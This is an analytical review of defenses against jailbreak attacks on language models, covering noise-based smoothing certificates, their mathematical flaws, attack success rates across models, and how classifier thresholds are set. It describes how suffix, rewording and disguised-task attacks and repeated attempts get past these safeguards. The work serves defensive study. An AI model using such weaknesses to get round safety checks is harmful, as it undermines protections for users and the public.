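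The table compares this defense with four others. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which rewords the copies without garbling them first. The perplexity filter blocks text that looks statistically unlike normal language. The mixed attack combines several rewording strategies. Both SemanticSmooth and the new defense used a trained network to choose their operations.

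| Defense | Vicuna: accuracy | Vicuna: suffix attack succeeds | Vicuna: rewording attack succeeds | Vicuna: mixed attack succeeds | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: rewording attack succeeds | GPT-3.5: mixed attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 63.2% | 56% | 64% |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7% | 0% | 96% | 80% | 62.5% | 42% | 64% |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3% | 0% | 6% | 37% | 47.2% | 8% | 40% |
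| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 44.0% | 34% | 56% |
| SemanticSmooth | 35.4% | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 58.7% | 24% | 38% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 36.7% | 0% | 20% | 38% | 61.2% | 12% | 31% |

Repair recovered about 90% of the accuracy that SmoothLLM had lost, compared with about 60% when the system chose repairs at random. Repair also cut the suffix attack's success rate from 7.2% to 0% on Vicuna and from 10.3% to 1.0% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the extra changes that repair makes to the text, which leave less of the attacker's exact wording.

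The perplexity filter stopped every suffix attack on Vicuna with almost no loss of accuracy, so an operator worried only about gibberish suffixes has little reason to add noise. The case for noise depends on how well it stops rewording attacks, and even the best version let through between 12% and 38% of them on these two models. When Lin and colleagues let the rewording attack adapt to each defense, its success rate against their own defense rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. They could not adapt the suffix attack because it needs to follow gradients through the whole system.

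Robey and colleagues reported a 29-fold cut in the success rate of rewording attacks on GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues used the same attack method but measured a fall only from 56% to 34%. The two studies used different sets of harmful requests, so a success rate from one set may be a poor guide to another.

No single kind of noise works well against both attacks. In a test with ten copies and 10% noise, changing characters cut the suffix attack's success rate to between 3% and 10%, but the rewording attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Changing whole words cut the rewording attack's success rate to between 50% and 60%, but the suffix attack succeeded at least 17% of the time. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing mixes the two kinds of noise because an operator does not know which attack to expect.

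Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable. A system could use the noisy copies only to decide whether to refuse, then answer the original prompt. Harmless users would then be worse off only when the system wrongly refused their prompts. Lin and colleagues' equations describe such a system, but in their worked example the model answers the repaired text, so it is unclear how they obtained the accuracy figures.

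Robey and colleagues report that a variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt kept the model's full accuracy on the same instructions, with similar protection. That protection is hard to reconcile with the rule they describe, under which the system answers the original prompt if even one noisy copy gets a harmless answer. During an attack, a copy would usually get a harmless answer because the noise had broken the attack, but the original prompt would still contain it.

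The added computing time is harder to eliminate. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, 1.6 seconds with two, and 0.7 seconds with one. Lin and colleagues recommend two copies for operators who need speed.

### A guarantee that two copies cannot meet

Lin and colleagues call their defense guaranteed because of a theorem about majority votes. Let p be the probability that one noisy copy of an attack gets a refusal, n the number of copies, and f the failure rate that the operator will accept. The majority refuses with probability at least 1 − f if

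p ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/f) / (2n)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent trials falls far from its expected value. Here, the share of refusals falls short of p by more than the square-root term with probability at most f. If p exceeds one half by at least that term, refusals fail to win the vote with probability at most f.

For a 95% guarantee, f is 0.05. With ten copies, the square-root term is 0.39, so each copy must refuse with a probability p of at least about 0.89. With two copies, the term is 0.87, so p would have to be at least 1.37, which is impossible. The theorem therefore gives no 95% guarantee with fewer than six copies, including the two that Lin and colleagues recommend for speed.

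The two-copy defense can still reach 95%. Hoeffding's inequality gives only a conservative bound, and the exact probability is easy to calculate. A tie counts as a refusal, so an attack succeeds only if both copies accept it. If each copy independently refuses with probability p, both accept with probability (1 − p)², which is below 5% once p is about 0.78.

| Copies | Refusal probability the theorem needs | Refusal probability an exact count needs |
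|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | 0.78 |
| 6 | Over 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Lin and colleagues describe their bound as tight and the condition as required. The exact figures show that the condition is sufficient but far from necessary when there are few copies. An operator can instead use the binomial formula, which Robey and colleagues had already used in their certificate.

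The low requirement for two copies causes more false refusals, because a single refusal now blocks the prompt. Suppose noise makes the model refuse a harmless question in 10% of copies. With two copies, the user gets a false refusal 19% of the time. With ten copies, at least five would have to refuse, which happens only 0.2% of the time.

In the two-copy setting, the suffix attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 49.4% to between 0.5% and 1.0%, depending on the kind of noise. If all the attack prompts behaved alike, each copy must have refused with probability at least 0.9, well above 0.78. Lin and colleagues tested this setting only against suffix attacks, and rewording attacks are harder to stop.

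A more serious weakness is that nobody knows p for an attack that has not happened yet. The theorem accounts for unlucky noise draws, but it does not limit how well an attacker can choose a prompt. If a new rewording survives in 60% of copies, running more copies makes the wrong answer more certain.

Lin and colleagues also derive a minimum noise level by assuming that p rises by at least a fixed amount with each extra percentage point of noise. They call that amount a Lipschitz constant, which is normally an upper limit on how fast something can change, but the derivation needs a lower limit. The mathematics does not guarantee that more noise will produce more refusals. Robey and colleagues found cases where heavier noise raised the measured attack success rate, because the model replied that the text made no sense and the judge counted this as a successful attack.

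### Training on noise and adapting its level

A model performs better on noisy inputs if its training included noise. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each noise level, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes such training as typically necessary for a useful certificate.

Li's *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested this on language models that sort network connections into normal traffic and several types of attack. Each connection is a list of numbers, such as packet counts, which the system converts to text for the model. Li could therefore add Gaussian noise to the numbers before the conversion and use Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius. The training set contained every original example and two noisy copies of each.

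On one dataset with four classes, the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3 gave correct answers certified at a radius of 0.05 for only 20.6% of connections, worse than guessing. Training on noise raised this to 76%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from about 84% for the ordinary model on clean data to 82% for the noise-trained model's majority answer.

The noise in training has to resemble the noise in use. When Li also added noise to numbers that had none in training, certified accuracy fell from 76% to 4%. On another dataset, the same recipe reached only 4%, and Li had to double the number of noisy copies in training to get 76%.

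These results may not carry over to chat, because missing words may change a prompt's meaning more than a small error changes the meaning of a packet count. Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to prompts by fine-tuning a language model on the noise used to smooth it. Both methods require the operator to be able to retrain the model, while SmoothLLM works with any model that accepts prompts. Training also doesn't reduce the number of copies used at run time, which was 220 for each connection in Li's system.

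Another way to reduce the loss is to match the noise to the input. A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still make sense, so a fixed noise level protects long texts less than it could. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens at a rate that rises with the text's length. The rate is 1 − k/length, where k is roughly the number of tokens to keep, but it never drops below a set minimum.

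Suppose the minimum rate is 80% and k is 40. A text of 200 tokens loses 80% of them and a text of 1,000 tokens loses 96%, so each keeps about 40. Replacing one token in the longer text then affects 4% of copies, instead of 20% at a fixed rate of 80%. If every copy gives the same answer, a certificate can cover 16 replaced tokens instead of three.

The proof is harder when an attacker adds or removes tokens, because this changes the input's length and therefore the noise level. Huang and colleagues work out the worst case for each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, and certify a number of edits only if the guarantee holds for every combination.

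They tested the method on four tasks, including spam detection and sorting film reviews by sentiment. It increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and lost 0% to 2% accuracy compared with earlier certified methods. They also report that the number of altered texts a typical certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible alterations by millions, so this gain may amount to only about five tokens.

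AdaptDel makes better use of noise but does not reduce the computation required. Huang and colleagues ran their classifier on 1,000 noisy copies of the input for each answer and 4,000 for each certificate. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Running a large chat model thousands of times per prompt would be impractical.

### Newer models and real products

Most of the chat models in these studies are old. Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 date from 2023 or earlier and are unusually easy to attack with suffixes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried suffixes developed on other models, with up to 15 attempts per request, and got harmful answers to 100% of requests on Vicuna and 99% on GPT-3.5, but to only 15% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On Claude, asking 15 times without a suffix worked better, at 5%.

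Newer models now largely resist the attack that noise handles best, but they remain vulnerable to attacks that disguise the request inside another task, which noise handles worst. With up to 36 attempts, the strongest of these succeeded on 98% of requests for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.

In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on two more recent small models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 plainly harmful requests and 250 harmless ones from a set designed to provoke false refusals. The usefulness score averages three ratings of the answers to harmless requests.

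| Model and defense | Harmful requests answered | False refusals | Usefulness score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 3.7% | 2.4% | 76% | 72 s |
| Qwen3.5, SmoothLLM | 11.5% | 10.0% | 60% | 825 s |
| Qwen3.5, erase-and-check | 2.6% | 2.8% | 75% | 86 s |
| Llama 3.1, none | 2.5% | 8.0% | 76% | 14 s |
| Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 10.0% | 67% | 59 s |
| Llama 3.1, erase-and-check | 0% | 46.8% | 56% | 19 s |

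SmoothLLM made both models roughly three times as likely to answer a plainly harmful request. The noise may hide the words a model uses to recognise the request as harmful. SmoothLLM also made both models slower, less useful, and more likely to refuse harmless requests. An operator who judged the defense only by its results against attacks would miss these effects.

Mia and colleagues also ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1, with 50 harmful requests for each. SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate from 34% to 20%, and erase-and-check reduced it to 21%. The suffix attack failed on all 50 requests with no defense and succeeded once with SmoothLLM. Against an attack that disguises the request as a programming task, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate only from 62% to 60%.

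A much simpler defense, adding a safety reminder to the prompt, did better. It cut the average to 6.4% without extra copies, but raised false refusals on Llama 3.1 from 8% to 22%.

Adding noise to the user's prompt also gives incomplete protection when a model works as an agent, because harmful instructions can arrive later, in a web page, a tool's output or the agent's stored memory. In one of Mia and colleagues' tests on agents, erase-and-check cut harmful final answers from 11.5% to 1.9%, but about 90% of the agent's plans remained unsafe. They describe one certified defense, SMSR, that hides random parts of the agent's memory instead of the prompt, but its developers tested it mostly on artificial business scenarios.

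None of these studies documents a leading AI company using a noise-based certified defense in a product. This is only weak evidence about what companies do, since the studies test published methods and not internal systems. Meta's Prompt Guard, a published safeguard, is a trained classifier and adds no noise. In Mia and colleagues' tests, it stopped all nine attacks but also refused all 250 harmless requests.

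## Choosing a noise level for a language model defense

An operator who adds noise to prompts has to choose how many characters to change and how many copies to run. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) offers a procedure for making these choices. It uses a version of SmoothLLM's certificate that allows for the possibility that an attack may still work after the noise is added. Like Pathiraja and Reiter's method for choosing ε, the procedure starts from the risk an organisation will accept.

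### From an accepted risk to a vote of ten

In their worked example, an organisation runs Llama 2 and wants the majority vote to stop suffix attacks at least 95% of the time.

1. The organisation accepts a residual success rate of 5%. This is the share of noisy copies on which an attack may still work after enough of its suffix has changed.
2. It measures how attack success falls as more of the suffix changes. For randomly replaced characters, the results on Llama 2 fit the curve 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of changed characters.
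3. It finds where the curve drops to 5%. That happens at k = 5.49, so the threshold is 6 characters.
4. It calculates how often the noise reaches that threshold. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and a noise level of 10% changes 24. On average ten of these fall in the suffix, and at least six do in 97.8% of copies.
5. It multiplies the two probabilities. Each copy is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. This cautiously treats every copy with fewer than six changes as a win for the attacker.
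6. It applies the binomial formula to the vote. With ten copies and ties counted as safe, the attacker needs six harmful answers, and gets them about 2 times in 100,000.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough. Two would be enough under their formula, because the attack would have to survive in both, which happens 0.5% of the time. An organisation that prefers to keep ten copies could use less noise and lose less accuracy. The table repeats steps 4 to 6 for other noise levels.

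| Characters changed | At least six in the suffix | One copy is safe, at least | Vote of ten is safe, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (5%) | 38% | 36% | 27% |
| 16 (6.7%) | 73% | 69% | 94.5% |
| 17 (7.1%) | 79% | 75% | 98% |
| 24 (10%) | 98% | 93% | over 99.99% |

On these assumptions, the lowest noise level that meets the 95% target is about 7%.

The answer depends heavily on details that look minor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested noise that replaces one block of neighbouring characters, and the curve for Llama 2 became 0.165 × e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427. This curve falls to 5% only at 28 changed characters, but a noise level of 10% changes just 24, so the same model, attack and accepted risk give no certificate. In their own example for this kind of noise, they accept a residual success rate of 10% instead.

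### What an average hides

The procedure's 5% limit applies to a single suffix, which may work in at most 5% of random draws of the noise. But the curve in step 2 comes from the average success of many attacks, and very different sets of attacks can have the same average. The table shows this for copies in which enough characters have changed.

| How the attacks behave | Average success per copy | Vote of ten fails |
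|---|---|---|
| Every attack works on 5% of copies | 5% | 0.0003% |
| A quarter of attacks work on 20% of copies | 5% | 0.2% |
| A tenth of attacks work on half of copies | 5% | 3.8% |
| One attack in 20 works on every copy | 5% | 5% |

Voting makes failure extremely rare if every attack has the same 5% chance of working on each copy. But if one attack in 20 always works and the rest never do, the failure rate stays at 5% however many copies vote. In practice the rate would be higher, because attackers don't pick their prompts at random, and someone who finds a suffix that always works will keep using it.

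Differential privacy rules out this kind of averaging because its limit must hold even for the person a release exposes most. An agency that published one record in 20 exactly and protected the rest perfectly could not report the average as its ε.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's measurements suggest that real attacks differ from one another. If their curve for replaced characters also holds at zero changes, only about 30% of the attack prompts worked on Llama 2 without noise. After six changes, 4.4% work, which is about one in seven of the prompts that had worked, assuming noise does not make failed prompts succeed. An attacker has no reason to send prompts that fail without noise, so the relevant success rate is one in seven. At that rate, the vote of ten fails about 0.2% of the time, a hundred times as often as in step 6.

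The constant at the end of the curve also implies that 1.3% of attack prompts succeed however many characters change. Some of these apparent successes may be mistakes by the program that judges the answers. Others may be requests that Llama 2 would answer with any suffix, and using more copies will not stop those.

An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attack works on 5% of noisy copies, or that one attack in 20 works on every copy and the rest never work. The operator could distinguish these cases with a quick test, running each of 500 attacks on two noisy copies and counting how many succeed on both. The count would be about one in the first case and 25 in the second. Publishing the success rate of each attack would be better still, because the operator needs to plan for the one that succeeds most often.

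There may be a stronger attack than the worst one known. Rewording attacks, which survive changed characters better than suffixes do, need a higher threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say an operator must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. They tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters. They also assume that an attacker cannot adapt to the noisy copies within a vote, though they acknowledge that one could in theory prepare an attack using a substitute model.

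### Twenty attempts

A certificate for one prompt also does not account for repeated attempts. Suppose a defense fails 5% of the time and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts. The defense stops all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability about 64%.

An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, much as privacy losses accumulate under composition. The closest match in differential privacy is δ, a small probability that also adds up. The chance that a defense fails at least once is at most the sum of its chances of failing on each attempt, so an operator can keep the overall chance to at most 5% over 20 attempts by holding each attempt to 0.25%. The attempts need not be independent, but the 0.25% limit must hold for each one whatever the attacker has learned from earlier ones. An average success rate over a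 fixed set of old attacks does not establish that limit.

Attempts can depend on one another. If one suffix in 20 always works, repeating a suffix that failed is pointless, but trying 20 different ones gives the same 64% chance of success. Attackers also learn from refusals, which can raise their chances with each try. To make repetition useless, an operator could reuse the same noise whenever the same prompt arrives, much as Microsoft's devices reuse a stored answer, but an attacker could get new noise by changing one letter of the prompt.

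A limit on each account's total risk, similar to a privacy budget, would be hard to enforce. The operator would have to identify attempted attacks, including the successful ones that the safeguard failed to detect, and recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. LinkedIn had to assume that its analysts did not pool their answers, but people who attack chatbots share their methods openly.

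Renewing the allowance each day would also weaken the limit, as it did for Apple's daily budget. An attacker who makes twenty attempts a day, each with a 0.25% chance of success, has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in a day and a 78% chance over a month. An operator could stop renewing the allowance for accounts with many blocked prompts, but this would also lock out some chemists and security researchers whose harmless questions trigger the safeguard.

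Tracking attempts also means keeping users' data. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests. It expects some attacks will always get through, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that rates an attack as less serious if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and as more serious if it works on the first or second try. That is sensible for attacks carried out by hand, but an attacker with a script can retry many times with little effort.

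### How Anthropic sets the strictness of its classifiers

Anthropic's main safeguards use classifiers instead of noise. A classifier is a model that scores a conversation for harm, and the system blocks the conversation if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, so choosing a threshold involves much the same tradeoff as choosing a noise level.

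In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. A weapons project needs many correct answers. If it needs ten, and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at each, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of getting all ten is about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle because the same method works across questions.

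Their prototype was built mainly for robustness. About 183 active participants attacked it for more than 3,000 hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

For a later version, the researchers first set limits on false refusals. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. For single questions from WildChat, the limit was 5%. The researchers then tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. The Census Bureau's accuracy targets worked in a similar way.

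This version blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thresholds are not the only reason refusals fell from 44%, because this version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

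The 0.38% figure is an average over all users, and people who asked about chemistry were blocked much more often. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a difficult science test. A limit on the average allowed this, just as an accurate national total can hide large errors in the counts for small towns. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection.

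In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed by checking most conversations only lightly. A test that takes very little compute scores the model's internal activity as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of live traffic, the first test sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier. The researchers compared four designs, adjusting each one's thresholds on WildChat.

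| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Internal test, then a classifier (final design) | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

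Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop does not come from the new design.

The evidence on cost is strong, but the evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. Even assuming the attempts were independent, two equally weak systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time.

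Anthropic chose much stricter settings for Fable 5 because it judged that the model could give real help to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 5% figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05% because it counts whole sessions and covers far more topics.

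Within three months, Anthropic had changed the settings in both directions. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

For biology, the company instead loosened its safeguards after launch. It had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and stopped some users' sessions partway through a task. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions, although professional work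 in areas such as virology still triggers them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a further change in September that could cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users.

The Census Bureau also started with strong protection and loosened it after complaints. But much of Anthropic's August change came from a classifier that was better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones. Unlike just moving the threshold, improving the classifier can reduce false refusals without letting more attacks through.

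### Running the costly certificate less often

Operators of noise-based defenses also need to reduce computation, since a certificate may take thousands of model runs per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a faster test, called a proxy certificate, that can substitute for the full certificate. The model runs on one noisy copy of the input, and the input passes if the model's confidence is above a threshold.

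To set the threshold, the researchers run the full certificate on a few hundred ordinary inputs. A wrong approval occurs when the low-compute test approves an input after an attacker has changed the answer, which can happen only with inputs that the full certificate does not certify. The researchers choose the lowest threshold at which the test approves few enough of the uncertified inputs.

To keep wrong approvals below 5% even when an attacker alters the input, the limit on unaltered inputs must be lower. The formula for Gaussian noise gives that lower limit. For images with σ = 0.5 and an alteration of distance 0.14, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%.

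| Method, on ImageNet pictures | Model runs per picture | Pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56% |
| Cheap test, then the full certificate if it rejects | 829 | 72% |

Fifty of the 51 runs are used to determine the majority answer, and the other is used for the test. The combined method certifies slightly more than the full certificate because some of the test's approvals are wrong.

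The saving shrinks quickly for larger alterations. In an experiment on sorting news articles by topic, the low-compute test alone certified 71% of texts against one inserted token, compared with 89% for the full certificate. Against three inserted tokens, the figures were 24% and 62%.

For a chatbot, the main problem is again that the 5% limit is an average across all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can be higher for rare kinds of input. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the test could wrongly approve all of them and still be well within the limit. An operator could set the threshold using only attack prompts, but the guarantee assumes that future inputs, before any alteration, resemble the ones used to set it. Attackers can break that assumption because they choose what they send. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as monitoring and auditing large datasets,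 where occasional errors are tolerable. Those uses suit the method better than blocking dangerous requests.

### A selection procedure drawn from the privacy record

No study has tested a complete procedure for choosing a noise level in a deployed chatbot. The procedure below combines steps that statistical agencies took, or should have taken, with lessons from Anthropic's classifiers. A step counts as supported if it has evidence from both privacy and language model safeguards, and as inferred if it has evidence only from privacy.

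| Step | Evidence from privacy | Evidence from model safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the uses to preserve | Israel's health ministry built its tests around what researchers needed | Chemistry and biology users had far more false refusals than average | Supported |
| Set accuracy targets first | Census Bureau and Israel's ministry | Sharma and colleagues fixed limits on false refusals before choosing thresholds | Supported |
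| Publish trial results | Users found errors in the Census Bureau's demonstration files, and the Bureau reduced them | None before launch | Inferred |
| Sweep the noise level | Census Bureau ran its software more than 600 times | Sharma and colleagues swept thresholds, not noise | Supported for thresholds, inferred for noise |
| Name who decides | A Census Bureau committee set ε, and the Commerce Department later banned noise | None | Inferred |
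| Fix when to revisit | Apple's budget renewed daily with no total | Curves for attack success differ by model and attack | Supported for new models and attacks, inferred for fixed dates |

Suppose a university wants to protect a study assistant. It would start by listing what students use it for, such as chemistry homework, laboratory safety and translation, and set a separate target for each use. It might aim to keep false refusals below 1% in every category. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs to test about 300 harmless prompts per category and see no refusals. It should also limit how much accuracy the assistant may lose to noise. If that limit were a tenth of the assistant's accuracy, Lin and colleagues' results would rule out SmoothLLM on both models they tested.

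The university also needs a limit on risk, which the Census Bureau never set. It could require that an attacker who makes 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. That allows a failure rate of about 0.05% per attempt, measured against the strongest attack the university can find rather than the average one. If no noise level meets both the accuracy targets and the risk limit, the university should use another defense or leave out the dangerous capability. Nobody has shown that operators would keep to such a limit under pressure, and the Census Bureau's experience suggests that many would not.

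The university should include a noise level of zero in the sweep and run the sweep on different prompts from those it uses to report the result. Settings tuned on a set of attacks look better on that set than they will on new ones. The Census Bureau tuned on older data for a different reason, to protect privacy. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining their two scores on the same attacks they used to compare the combinations, but they then had people attack the final system afresh.

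The Census Bureau can publish exactly how it draws its noise without weakening its privacy guarantee, but a university that published trial results showing which attacks survived its noise would show attackers what works. The university could safely publish its full results on harmless prompts, which students need in order to object to the noise level. For attacks, it could give outside testers access and publish only the success rates.

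Naming who decides makes someone answerable for the choice, but others can still overturn it, as the ban on noise showed. Something similar happened to Fable 5. Three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of the Amazon report. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with the stricter classifier in place. Anthropic's announcements explain its settings in some detail but attribute them to the company as a whole, without naming a person or committee.

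An operator can change a noise level overnight, whereas an agency cannot withdraw a table that people have already copied. Operators can therefore reasonably start strict and loosen later, as Anthropic did, provided that users know when the next review will be. The university might review its settings every three months, and immediately after a change of model, a new kind of attack or a rise in false refusals. But a harmful answer, like a leaked record, cannot be taken back, so changing a setting later mainly helps when it was too strict.

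The comparison with privacy is weakest in the sweep over noise levels. For a given statistic, more noise always gives a smaller ε, so an agency knows which direction to search. But more noise in a prompt can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, as SmoothLLM did in Mia and colleagues' tests. An operator therefore has to measure every level and cannot assume that more noise is safer.

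An agency that must publish detailed tables has few good substitutes for noise, while an operator can buy a classifier. Running the model ten times and taking a vote costs about ten times as much as running it once, whereas Anthropic reports that its latest classifiers add 1%. For many operators, the right noise level is probably zero. The exceptions are operators who need a proof and whose task is small enough to run thousands of times, such as sorting short texts.

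## Checking and explaining a safety certificate

An operator who runs a model thousands of times per prompt to obtain a proof needs that proof to be correct. At least one published certificate for language models is wrong, and a reader can find the mistake by following its proof to the last line.

### A certificate recomputed

Cheng and colleagues tested their token-hiding defense, Certified Semantic Smoothing, on Meta's Llama 3 8B. When the system keeps 70% of the tokens, they report a median certified radius of 8 tokens and 67.9% accuracy on a general-knowledge test. When it keeps 10%, the radius rises to 28 tokens but accuracy falls to 34.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

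The radius depends on the margin, which is the leading answer's share of the votes minus the runner-up's, or pA − pB. Their theorem certifies a prompt against r altered tokens if the margin is above 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is again the chance that a copy shows none of the altered tokens. The proof below the theorem gives a different condition.

At worst, an attacker moves a fraction 1 − ρ of the votes from A to B. This cuts A's lead by 2(1 − ρ), so A stays ahead if pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ).

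The margin required in the theorem is exactly 1 lower than the margin required in its proof. Since the margin can never exceed 1, this error removes most of the requirement. The proof's version is correct. It agrees with the token-hiding bound for two answers, and Levine and Feizi had published the same condition for images in 2019.

The theorem is false, which can be shown with an example model from Cheng and colleagues' paper that answers B whenever the prompt contains one trigger token. Suppose the model answers A on every copy of the original prompt, and the system keeps 70% of the tokens. If an attacker swaps in the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and B wins. The theorem would still certify the original prompt, because its margin of 1 is above 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

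The algorithm for computing the radius uses the theorem's condition. The table compares the reported radii with the largest ones the proof allows, assuming every copy gets the same verdict.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | General-knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
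| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The slip does not explain all of the reported radii. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies per prompt at 99.9% confidence, which again limits the provable share to 99.993%. With that share, the theorem's condition allows at most 7 altered tokens when 70% of tokens are kept and 13 when 50% are kept. They report higher medians, 8 and 15, and elsewhere an average of 14.6 at 70%. The text also gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but the table lists 4.2 as its average radius and 62.1% as its certified accuracy.

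The measured results do not depend on the theorem. With 70% of tokens kept, a suffix attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model may well withstand more altered tokens than anyone can prove from its votes. But an operator who chose the recommended 70% setting would have no certificate. With 10% kept, the operator could certify up to six altered tokens, while attack suffixes are usually about 20 tokens long. The low accuracy at that setting would matter less if the system used the noisy copies only to decide whether to refuse.

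### What an outside check requires

The best-known audit of a privacy claim, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), tested Backpropagation Clipping, a way of training models with noise. The method's developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at reading handwritten digits with an ε of only 0.21. The audit found an error in the code, although the theory was correct.

The auditors added one deliberately mislabelled image to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image if its error on that image was below a fixed threshold. They made this guess correctly for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly for 174 of those trained without it. The detection rate was therefore 28 times the false-alarm rate, whereas an ε of 0.21 allows it to be at most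 about 1.23 times as high. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

The noise has to match the largest change that one training example can cause. The code divided that change by the batch size of 4,096 images, although an earlier step had accounted for the batch size. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate.

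Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They could test the claim because the developers released their code and exact settings, and because an auditor may pick the training example that a method protects worst.

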